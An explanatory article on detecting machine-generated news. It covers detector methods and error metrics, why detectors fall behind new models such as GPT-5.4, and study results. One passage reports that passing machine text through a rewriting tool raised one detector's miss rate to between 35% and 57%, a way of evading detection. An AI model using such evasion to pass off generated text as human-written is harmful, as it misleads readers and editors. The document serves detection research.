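# Detecting machine-generated news: why detectors lag behind new generators, from GPT-4 and Vicuna to the models of 2026

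## What do detectors of generated news look for, and how are they scored?

Generated news is news text written by a language model, whether its claims are true or false. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word of a passage. By doing this repeatedly, it can write a fluent article on almost any subject. Such news is now common. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly machine-written. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, seven disclosed any use of AI.

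Because readers cannot rely on disclosure, editors, platforms and researchers use detection software. In 2019, OpenAI published an early detector for the output of its own model GPT-2. Most detectors since then have learned from samples of machine text, which can only come from existing models. When a new model is released, they may miss much of its output until their developers update them. How much that matters depends on what a detector measures and how its mistakes are counted.

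### Authorship and truth

An authorship detector judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Judging whether an article's claims are true requires a separate tool, a fake-news classifier. Fake news here means an article that presents false claims as news, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Human-written and generated news can each be true or false. A court reporter's accurate account of a verdict is human and true, while a celebrity divorce that a gossip writer made up is human and false. A weather report that a model wrote from correct forecast data is generated and true. This case is common, as Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 81% of weather coverage in newspapers owned by Advance Publications. An article in which a chatbot invented a quotation is generated and false. This is common too, since the same researchers found invented claims in 41% of the articles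 that Pangram labelled as AI-generated.

A perfect authorship detector would flag an accurate weather report written by a machine and pass a person's story about a made-up divorce, while a perfect fake-news classifier would do the opposite. Both would pass an accurate court report written by a person and flag a machine-written article containing an invented quotation.

Researchers have often treated detecting fake news and detecting machine-generated news as the same task. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the habit to 2019 work on Grover, a model that could write whole fake articles. Grover's makers described their goal as detecting fake news, but they tested whether software could tell Grover's articles from human ones. Much later research also counted every machine-written article as fake, which was tolerable while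 few people except propagandists had a reason to generate news. Su and colleagues instead built test collections that include both true and fake articles from both people and machines. The larger collection holds 8,168 true and 4,084 fake articles by people, and 4,169 true and 4,084 fake articles by ChatGPT. The true ChatGPT articles are paraphrases of human originals.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

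Most detectors in commercial use are trained detectors, which learn to judge authorship from labelled examples of human and generated text. The usual starting point is a pretrained encoder such as RoBERTa, a language model that converts a passage into a list of numbers summarising it rather than generating text. The builder first gathers articles known to be written by people, which in practice means articles from before ChatGPT. For each one, the builder has a generator (the language model that writes the text) produce an article on the same subject. *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023) did this for news by giving eight generators the headlines of real articles. Without this matching, the detector might learn only that the machine articles happened to be shorter or more often about science. The builder then fine-tunes the encoder on the labelled texts, adjusting its internal weights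 until it gives generated texts a score near 1 and human texts a score near 0. Finally, the builder picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it.

A trained detector learns whatever features separate human-written from machine-written examples, and it works very well on text like its training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that OpenAI's own detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words, so a headline gives such a detector little evidence.

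Pangram's detector uses a more elaborate version of this method. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, the company's own account, Emi and Spero (2024) start from about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021. Generating a machine counterpart for each would cost too much, and most would add nothing new to the training. So they train a first version on part of the pool, run it over the rest, and collect the human documents that it wrongly flags. They add these to the training set with new machine counterparts and resume training, which focuses it on the human writing that most resembles a machine's.

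A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples at all. The simplest kind measures predictability. A scoring model, which need not be the one that wrote the article, works through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes how probable each token was, given those before it. The detector averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

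Here L is the number of tokens. Generators tend to choose probable words, and people choose unlikely ones more often, so a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text. This signal is weak on its own. In OpenAI's 2019 tests, a threshold on total probability identified GPT-2 text with 83% to 85% accuracy, while a simple trained detector that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached at least 93% on the same kind of text.

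One reason is that the scoring model does not have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, illustrate this with a passage that GPT-4 wrote on request about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the request, the words look wildly improbable. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human and machine text alike, so a plain predictability test would credit it to a person. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It divides the log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how far the two models' own predictions for each next word diverge along the same text:

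score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

A strange topic raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other largely cancels the effect. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, which marks it as machine-generated.

*DetectGPT* (2023) instead compares the probability of a passage with the probabilities of slightly reworded versions. According to *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a small model writes the reworded versions and a scoring model computes the probabilities. Generated text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any rewording makes it less probable, whereas rewording human text doesn't consistently lower its probability. *DetectGPT* misclassified the capybara passage.

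A reader can also paste an article into a general-purpose model and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, tried this with ChatGPT. For some time the approach had a poor reputation, because such models favoured one answer regardless of the text and did worse than trained detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no web access and asked for a list of quoted evidence, then an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much of the prose a machine had produced. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts, level with Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged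 one of 9,687 human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, which has little to gain from that result. Accuracy still depends on the model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, attributed about 14% of the fully human documents in the sample to a machine.

A fact-checking system checks a text's claims, not its authorship. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, decides whether to search again, and selects at most eight passages. A language model then compares these with the claim and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. Finally, fixed rules check the verdict against the model's own assessment of the passages.

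Fact-checking systems depend heavily on evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from fact-checking organisations. GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of claims without any evidence, while InFact, which runs the same model on retrieved documents, got 72.4% right. For this reason the AVeriTeC competition, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes it, credits a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence for it. Finding the evidence is the hard part. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced small, hand-picked collections with full ones, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. These systems depend little on how an article is phrased, so a new generator does not by itself affect them, but they may find no evidence for a claim about something that happened that morning.

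*On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) lists watermarking alongside the detector families. In watermarking, the generator adds an invisible statistical signal to the text as it writes. Only someone who controls the generator can set this up, so a newsroom with an article of unknown origin has to use the other methods.

### GPT-4 and Vicuna

Much of the research on generated news uses two generators from the spring of 2023. One is GPT-4, a proprietary model that OpenAI released that March. OpenAI does not share the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so people can use it only through OpenAI's services.

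LMSYS, a research group based at American universities, released Vicuna on 30 March 2023. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Training the version with 13 billion weights cost about $300. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the team estimated that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but described this evaluation as unscientific. Vicuna is an open model, so anyone can download, run and modify it, although the first release allowed only non-commercial use. Version 1.5, built on Meta's Llama 2, followed in August 2023, according to the project's page on the Python software index PyPI. Macko and colleagues included both GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B among the eight generators for their collection of 74,081 news texts in eleven languages, one of the few that allow the two to be compared on equal terms.

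OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with newer models. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) show GPT-5.5 in service in May 2026, and by the end of the year Desai and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1 Sol. Far stronger open models, mostly Chinese, have replaced Vicuna. They include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

### Thresholds and error rates

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four detectors by two University of Chicago economists, give the standard definitions. Let *s* be the score that a detector assigns to a text, with higher scores pointing to a machine, and let *τ* be the threshold. Then:

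false-positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a person wrote the text)

detection rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a language model wrote it)

The detection rate is the share of generated texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. Emi and Spero compare detectors after setting each, where they can, to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Hans and colleagues allow only 0.01%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that whoever deploys a detector should first decide how many false accusations are tolerable, then ask which product catches the most generated text.

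F1 combines two quantities in one figure. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are generated, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and recall, the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. It falls towards zero if either does, which makes it harder to inflate than accuracy. In the test set of Macko and colleagues, about nine texts in ten were machine-written, so three zero-shot detectors, including DetectGPT, scored 89% accuracy by flagging every text. The researchers ranked detectors by an F1 averaged over the human and machine classes, and the same three scored 0.47 out of 1. Detectors can also miss most machine-written text. *OpAI-Bench* (2026) follows news articles that a model rewrote in stages.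 At one intermediate stage, GPT-5.4, used as the detector, had an accuracy of 50.9% but an F1 on the machine text of only 8.1 out of 100, because it recognised hardly any of that text.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random generated text above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a detector can't be deployed without one. One detector trained by Macko and colleagues, built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.966, yet it wrongly flagged 42% of the human texts because the default threshold of 0.5 was too low. Hans and colleagues also found that AUROC is often unrelated to the detection rate when the permitted false-positive rate is below 1%, which is the range that matters when a flag amounts to an accusation.

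Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires a lot of text that people certainly wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from a control period early enough that any flag is almost certainly a mistake. An open detector flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4, run on 20,100 of them, flagged two, neither of which the open detector had flagged. For news, Pangram reports a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, or one article in 100,000. Jabarian and Imas measured 0.08% on 300 human news articles, a sample far too small to confirm or refute the company's figure.

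### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 900 of 10,000 newspaper articles are generated, close to the share that Russell and colleagues reported. A detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of the output of generators it was trained to detect. Suppose its detection rate then drops to 34% when all 900 articles come from a new generator. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reported that lower rate for Pangram on scientific abstracts, not news, generated by the newly released GPT-5.4.

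| | Known generator (90%) | New generator (34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated articles flagged | 810 | 306 |
| Generated articles missed | 90 | 594 |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 91 | 91 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

A new generator does not change the 9,100 human articles, so the detector still wrongly flags 91 of them. Because it also catches fewer generated articles, each flag is less likely to be correct. Accuracy barely changes, since even a program that flagged nothing would score 91%.

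The proportion of flags that are wrong depends on how many articles are generated as well as on the detector. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in only 0.7% of articles in the news pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. If 70 of 10,000 articles were generated, the same detector, even if it caught its full 90%, would flag 63 of them along with 99 human-written ones, so about three in five flags would be wrong.

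A stricter detector would largely avoid this problem, but it would still miss the 594 generated articles. At the 0.08% false-positive rate that Jabarian and Imas measured, it would flag only about seven human articles in the first example, and some 98% of its flags would be correct even after the new generator arrived. An editor who tracked only the number of flags would see it fall by more than half and could easily conclude that generated news was declining.

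## What happens to a detector when a new generator is released?

The 34% detection rate in the example above comes from one test of one new model. Other researchers have run the same detector on new models and found that it missed almost nothing. The result a newsroom should expect depends on the kind of detector, the kind of text and how soon after the release the test takes place. The evidence goes back to Grover, a 2019 article-writing model.

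### Turning the generator into the detector

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained the news generator Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles that some 5,000 news sites had published between December 2016 and March 2019. Grover treats an article as five fields: the site, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. In training it received some of the fields and learned to predict the others, so a user could supply a site, a date and a headline and get a body in that site's style. The largest version had the same architecture as the largest GPT-2 and the same number of weights, 1.5 billion. Human raters found propaganda slightly more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it, scoring it 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19 for the originals.

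Zellers and colleagues then trained Grover as a detector. They put a special marker at the end of each article and added one small layer that uses the model's internal state at that marker to classify the article as human or machine. They trained this detector on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 by Grover, and tested it on 8,000 more. For comparison, they did the same training with GPT-2, BERT (an encoder and the forerunner of RoBERTa) and FastText, a small program that classifies text only by which words and short phrases occur in it.

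The table shows the percentage of test articles that each detector classified correctly. Half of the articles were human, so guessing would score 50.

| Detector (number of weights) | Grover, 124 million | Grover, 355 million | Grover, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 99.8 | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| Grover (355 million) | 98.7 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 88.0 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
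| BERT-Large (340 million) | 93.7 | 78.9 | 68.0 |
| FastText (11 million) | 70.0 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

The best detector not based on Grover scored 70% on text from the largest Grover model, while a Grover detector scored 92%. Every detector did worse as the generator grew, and Grover detectors smaller than the generator scored below 81%.

The researchers concluded that developers should publish strong generators, because whoever has the generator can build the best detector. Publishing also gives propagandists the tool, but they thought a determined adversary could build one anyway, since training the largest Grover cost only about $25,000. The 92% accuracy is close to a best case, though, because the detector and generator shared an architecture and training data, and the detector started from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps, against 800,000 for the generator. Outsiders cannot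 do the same with GPT-4 and have to work from samples of its output.

A platform that finds a new propaganda account might have only a few dozen of its articles to train a detector on. Articles from a weaker related model help, but they only partly make up for the shortage. Zellers and colleagues tested this with the largest Grover model as the unknown generator. A detector trained on 16 to 256 of its articles and no other machine text was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers added articles from the 355-million-parameter Grover to bring the machine-written total to 5,000, accuracy rose to about 78%. It approached 92% only as the largest model's articles made up more of the training set.

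A detector can sometimes recognise text from another developer's model without training on samples of it. The Grover detector, trained only on Grover's articles, recognised news from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. GPT-2 was probably easy to detect because it had learned from general web pages and, in the sizes that the researchers compared, predicted the text of news articles much worse than Grover did.

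OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on GPT-2 in 2019. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested it on 300 human news articles and matching articles from four models of that year, and it did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.47. Even at its best threshold, it wrongly flagged 78% of the human articles. New generators cannot explain these false positives, because people wrote all of those articles before 2020. Some of the failure must have another cause, perhaps a mismatch between these articles and the human writing OpenAI used to train the detector.

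### Updates and modified copies

Many new generators are revisions of old ones, with the same name and a later date. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such revisions reduce a detector's performance. It covers 29 versions from seven model families, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and two lines of Claude. For each version, it has 150 machine-written and 150 human-written texts in each of five genres: news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and academic papers. For the machine-written news, the researchers gave the model the opening of a real article and had it write the rest.

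They ran 14 detectors and reported two in detail, the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, a trained detector hardened against paraphrased text. The table gives their AUROC on news alone for each model family's reference version and for a later or modified version.

| Change in the generator | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.93 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
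| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.90 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, version 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| Llama 2 chat to Vicuna 1.5 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.97 |
| Llama 2 chat to WizardMath | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.75 |
| Llama 2 chat to three pruned copies | 0.97 → 0.50 to 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.77 to 0.92 |

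With 150 articles on each side, a change of two or three hundredths could easily be chance. The drop on GPT-4o is far too large for that, and it happened within six months, while the product name stayed the same. RADAR's AUROC barely changed on the same articles, but on stories its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.83 to 0.72 over the same period. Updates sometimes made detection easier, though, as Fast-DetectGPT detected news from later versions of Alibaba's Qwen more easily than news from the first.

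The last three rows cover changes that people other than the original developer can make to an open model. WizardMath, like Vicuna 1.5, is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, specialised in mathematics. Vicuna's news was slightly easier to detect than Llama 2's, but RADAR's score fell by 0.17 on WizardMath. Pruning removes part of a model to make it smaller and faster. Fast-DetectGPT did no better than chance on one pruned copy.

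Yu and colleagues also condensed each detector's record on a family into one number, evolving model generalisation (EMG):

EMG = 100 × *μ* ÷ (*σ* + 1)

Here *μ* is the average change in AUROC between the reference version and the others, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those changes. For Fast-DetectGPT and GPT-4o, averaged over all five kinds of writing, AUROC changed by −0.026, −0.065, −0.058 and +0.003 for the four other versions. So *μ* is −0.037, *σ* is 0.027 and EMG is −3.6. Because *σ* is much smaller than 1, EMG is close to the average change in AUROC, expressed in hundredths.

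EMG can make a poor detector look good, because a detector that never worked has little performance to lose when a new generator is released. The highest average EMG of the 14 detectors, +3.9, went to a zero-shot detector that measures entropy, or how evenly a scoring model spreads probability over the possible next words. In another of the paper's tests, an entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.39 on fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, which is worse than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector lost only about 0.02 across versions of GPT-4o, less than Fast-DetectGPT did, but that small loss doesn't show that it is a good detector.

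As with Grover, training on text from an older relative of the new model helped, though unevenly. Yu and colleagues added texts from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to the training data of Text Fluoroscopy, another trained detector. Its average AUROC on the three later versions rose by about 0.05, to roughly 0.86. Adding texts from the first GPT-4o raised its average AUROC on later versions of GPT-4o by only about 0.01.

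### The first days and weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. That month, Ren and colleagues took 100 human-written abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and had several models summarise each one, write a new abstract from the summary and check the grammar. They ran the original and generated abstracts through Pangram 3.2, the current version of the detector.

Pangram classified all the human abstracts correctly and caught nearly all of those by older models, but it labelled 66 of the 100 by GPT-5.4 as fully human. Counting the other 34 as detected is generous, because they include any that it labelled as merely AI-assisted. With a sample of 100, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%, still far below the rate for older models. Detection of GPT-5.4 recovered markedly after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May.

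Outsiders do not know exactly what Pangram trains on, so Ren and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with training data they controlled. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on human-written sentences and sentences from one model, then tested it on sentences from others. The detection rate almost always exceeded 89% on the model it had trained on, but a detector trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The detection rate fell less when both models belonged to Google's Gemini family. The experiment used single sentences from scientific abstracts, which are much harder to judge than whole news articles, so the size of the drop does not carry over to news.

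Pangram had meanwhile published a very different figure in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026), a post on its website dated the day after the release. In one test, the company gave GPT-5.4 ten prompts it had written for an earlier model, and its detector flagged all ten answers. The prompts asked for essays, emails, stories, a crochet pattern and the like, but none asked for a news report. In a second test, the company generated 1,141 samples through OpenAI's programming interface, and the detector flagged 1,135 (99.5%) as fully machine-written. Masrour writes that the company had not yet trained directly on GPT-5.4's output.

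Masrour counted only "fully AI-generated" verdicts as successes, while Ren and colleagues also accepted "AI-assisted", so the gap between the two counts would be wider under a single standard. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say its cause is unclear. They suggest that the length of the texts may have mattered, or that their prompt and abstracts were unlike anything in Pangram's training data.

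### Tests in which detectors kept up

Independent researchers have also found commercial detectors working almost perfectly on recent models. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with the old GPT-2 detector. They collected 1,992 human passages in six genres. For each one, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a passage on the same topic and of similar length. The 300 news articles averaged 460 words.

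On news, Pangram missed no articles by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and one in 300 by each of the other two generators. The highest miss rates for GPTZero and Originality.ai were 1.7% and 1.0%, both on Claude Opus 4. The commercial detectors therefore lost almost no accuracy across four generators from three companies.

These figures partly depend on how Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds. For each detector in each genre, they chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the same passages they used to report results, which a publisher cannot do for future articles. When they applied one threshold of 0.5 to all six genres, Pangram still missed only 1.3% to 2.7% of the texts from each model and flagged no human passage. At the same threshold, Originality.ai missed 2.7% of the texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

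Even Pangram is weak on very short items. It missed 22% of the news passages under 50 words by Claude Opus 4 and 11% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were only nine such passages per model and that Pangram missed two by Claude and one by Gemini.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (May 2026) tested detectors to choose one for *Synthetic Sources?*, their study of the web pages that AI search engines cite. They took 200 human texts from before 2022, divided equally among research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. They had GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 200 counterparts, giving each model only the type of text and four opening words. Pangram and GPTZero each classified all 400 texts correctly. About 50 of the machine texts were news, and no misses in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about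 6%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos then tested the detectors on articles from the open web, where the results were much less clear. They sampled 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written material. After they counted each mixed verdict as either human or machine, Pangram judged 72 of the articles to be machine-written and GPTZero 73. If a machine wrote all 105, each detector missed about 30%. They could not confirm that assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the detectors agreed that 23 articles were human-written and disagreed on another 19. Detectors that did so well in the laboratory might still miss the same machine-written articles, but people may also have written some of what those sites publish. Nobody knows which models wrote the rest, when they wrote it, or how much an editor changed.

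### Why the results differ

Four of these tests ran Pangram on text from models that were recent at the time. The tests differed in what the models had to write and how the researchers prompted them.

| Test | Generator | Text | Request to the model | Share missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Scientific abstracts, no news | Rewrite a human abstract by way of a summary | 66% |
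| Masrour | GPT-5.4 | Mixed, no separate result for news | The company's own prompts | 0.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | News (300 articles per model) | Write on a given topic at a given length | 0% to 0.3% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | GPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four kinds, one quarter of it news | Continue from four opening words | 0% |

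Timing accounts for some of the spread in results. The newest models that Jabarian and Imas used were the two from the Claude 4 generation, whose version numbers carry the date 14 May 2025, and their paper is dated 26 August. Detector vendors could have added output from those models to their training data in between. GPT-5.3, likewise, was no longer OpenAI's latest model when Allaham and Diakopoulos published. A test run months after a release measures a detector that its developers have had time to update. Timing does not explain the difference between Ren and colleagues' results and Masrour's, however, because both tested GPT-5.4 in the month it came out, Masrour within a day of its release.

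The two results more likely differ because of what the models wrote. Pangram generated its 1,141 samples with its own pipeline for synthetic data, and those samples probably resemble its training texts more than an outsider's would. Ren and colleagues used a prompt and a set of abstracts that the company had not chosen. An unfamiliar prompt alone does not defeat the detector, because Pangram caught nearly everything that older models wrote from the same prompt and abstracts. It missed more when a new model was combined with an unfamiliar task. This explanation fits both results, but none of these researchers ran the experiment that would confirm it, which is to test the detector on GPT-5.4 in the week of its release with several prompts and genres, including news.

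*EvoBench* shows that the same generator update can affect a detector differently depending on the genre. When Anthropic moved from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.84 on news and from 0.94 to 0.46 on academic papers. RADAR's stayed at 1.00 on news and rose from 0.67 to 0.82 on academic papers. A poor result on academic papers is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector will do on news.

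Rewriting a text after it is generated can also make it harder to detect. Jabarian and Imas passed their machine texts through a commercial rewriting tool and scored them again. GPTZero had missed at most 1.7% of the news articles before rewriting, but missed between 35% and 57% afterward, depending on the model. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 3.7% of the rewritten articles. The generators were the same in both tests, so when a field test mixes new models with rewritten text, researchers can easily attribute to the models a loss that the rewriting caused.

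The remaining difference is the permitted false-positive rate. If it is very low, the threshold is high, and many of a new model's texts can fall below it even if they score only a little lower than its predecessors' texts. Jabarian and Imas tested Originality.ai on Claude Opus 4 across all six genres. When they allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of the human passages, it missed fewer than 1% of the model's texts. At a limit of 1% it missed 14%, and at 0.5% it missed 23%. At the strictest limit they tried, where it wrongly flagged about one human passage in 2,000, it missed 51%. Pangram missed 1.8% at the same limit.

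## Why does a detector fail on a model it has not seen?

A detector learns a boundary between the human-written and machine-generated articles in its training data. That data contains no articles from a new generator, so they could fall on either side of the boundary.

### One marker, three writers

Suppose a detector counts one stylistic marker in each article, such as a favourite phrase. Human articles average 2 uses of it and an old model's articles average 8, and both counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The natural threshold is 5, three standard deviations from either average. Then a new model's articles average 4, with the same spread.

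| Threshold | Old model's articles caught | New model's articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4.33 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold to 3 catches most of the new model's articles but also flags about one human article in six. The new model's articles overlap with human ones on this marker, and such overlap limits any detector.

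Accuracy on the old data did not show how well the detector would catch the new model's articles. Every threshold between 4 and 6 correctly classifies at least 97% of the human articles and at least 97% of the old model's, but the detection rate on the new model is 50% at one end of that range and 2% at the other.

### Rules that training cannot tell apart

Ren and colleagues state this in general terms. Let *H* be the distribution of human text, *A* the distribution of old machine text, and *h* a function that represents whatever has changed, so that *h*(*A*) is the distribution of new machine text. They assume that some rule separates *H* from both *A* and *h*(*A*), and that *h*(*A*) includes some texts that *A* does not. They claim that if a detector can represent a rich enough set of rules, many of those rules will separate *H* from *A* perfectly, but some of these will fail on *h*(*A*).

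The proof constructs a failing rule from a good one. Let *S* be the set of texts that the good rule labels human. It contains all human text and no machine text, old or new. Let *C* be a set of texts that only the new model writes:

*H*(*C*) = 0, *A*(*C*) = 0, *h*(*A*)(*C*) > 0

A second rule labels a text human if it lies in *S* or in *C*. No training text lies in *C*, so the two rules agree on all the training data and both score 100%. On the new model's output, the second rule labels every text in *C* human.

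This proves that a detector's rule can fail on a new model, but not that training will pick such a rule. Suppose a second marker, independent of the first, averages 2 in human articles and 8 in articles from both models. A detector that uses only the first marker catches 16% of the new model's articles, one that uses only the second catches 99.9%, and one that flags articles where the two counts total more than 10 catches 92%. All three classify more than 99.8% of the training articles correctly.

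Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined which cues detectors learn in training. They measured countable properties of each text, such as its number of paragraphs and its share of pronouns, and kept the 30 most useful of 38. They then trained conventional classifiers on two public collections: PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING, which covers a wider range, from peer reviews to news. They tested the best detector from each collection on texts by three models released after both collections were complete.

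| Generator | Texts | Missed by the PAN CLEF detector | Missed by the COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Each detector did poorly on a model that the other detected well. The COLING detector's low miss rates make it look better than it is, because these test texts were all machine-written. In a sample of 10,000 texts from its own collection, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones, or 74%. It probably caught most of GPT-5.2's output partly because it flags most texts. The PAN CLEF detector wrongly flagged 6% of the human-written texts in its own collection.

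The researchers then used SHAP, a technique that splits a verdict into contributions from each feature. The PAN CLEF detector relied most on the variety of parts of speech. The COLING detector relied on the number of paragraphs and on how small a text becomes when compressed. Half of the machine texts it detected had a single paragraph, while the human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17. That difference may reflect how the collection was put together more than how machines write. Some cues also reverse between the two collections. Modal verbs such as "might" make up 1.5% of the words in PAN CLEF's human texts and 0.9% in its machine texts, but 1.2% in COLING's human texts and 1.4% in its machine texts.

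The PAN CLEF detector's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.77 on COLING texts, about the score a program would get by flagging every one of them. Classifiers that judge whether news is true also learn shortcuts of this kind. Encoders such as RoBERTa don't depend on hand-picked features, so they may find more stable cues, but the same ambiguity arises in their training.

### Which unseen models slip through

In his University of Waterloo master's thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) measured how well RoBERTa detectors generalize between models from the same company. He fine-tuned each detector on human text and one model's output, then tested it on that model and others from the company. For OpenAI's models, the texts were news, academic writing and stories of at most 256 tokens. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over ten training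 runs.

| Trained on | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | o4-mini (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo caught nearly all of GPT-4o's text but barely a fifth of o4-mini's. The time between model releases does not fully explain such failures, since a detector trained on GPT-4.1 missed a quarter of o4-mini's text even though the two models came out in the same month.

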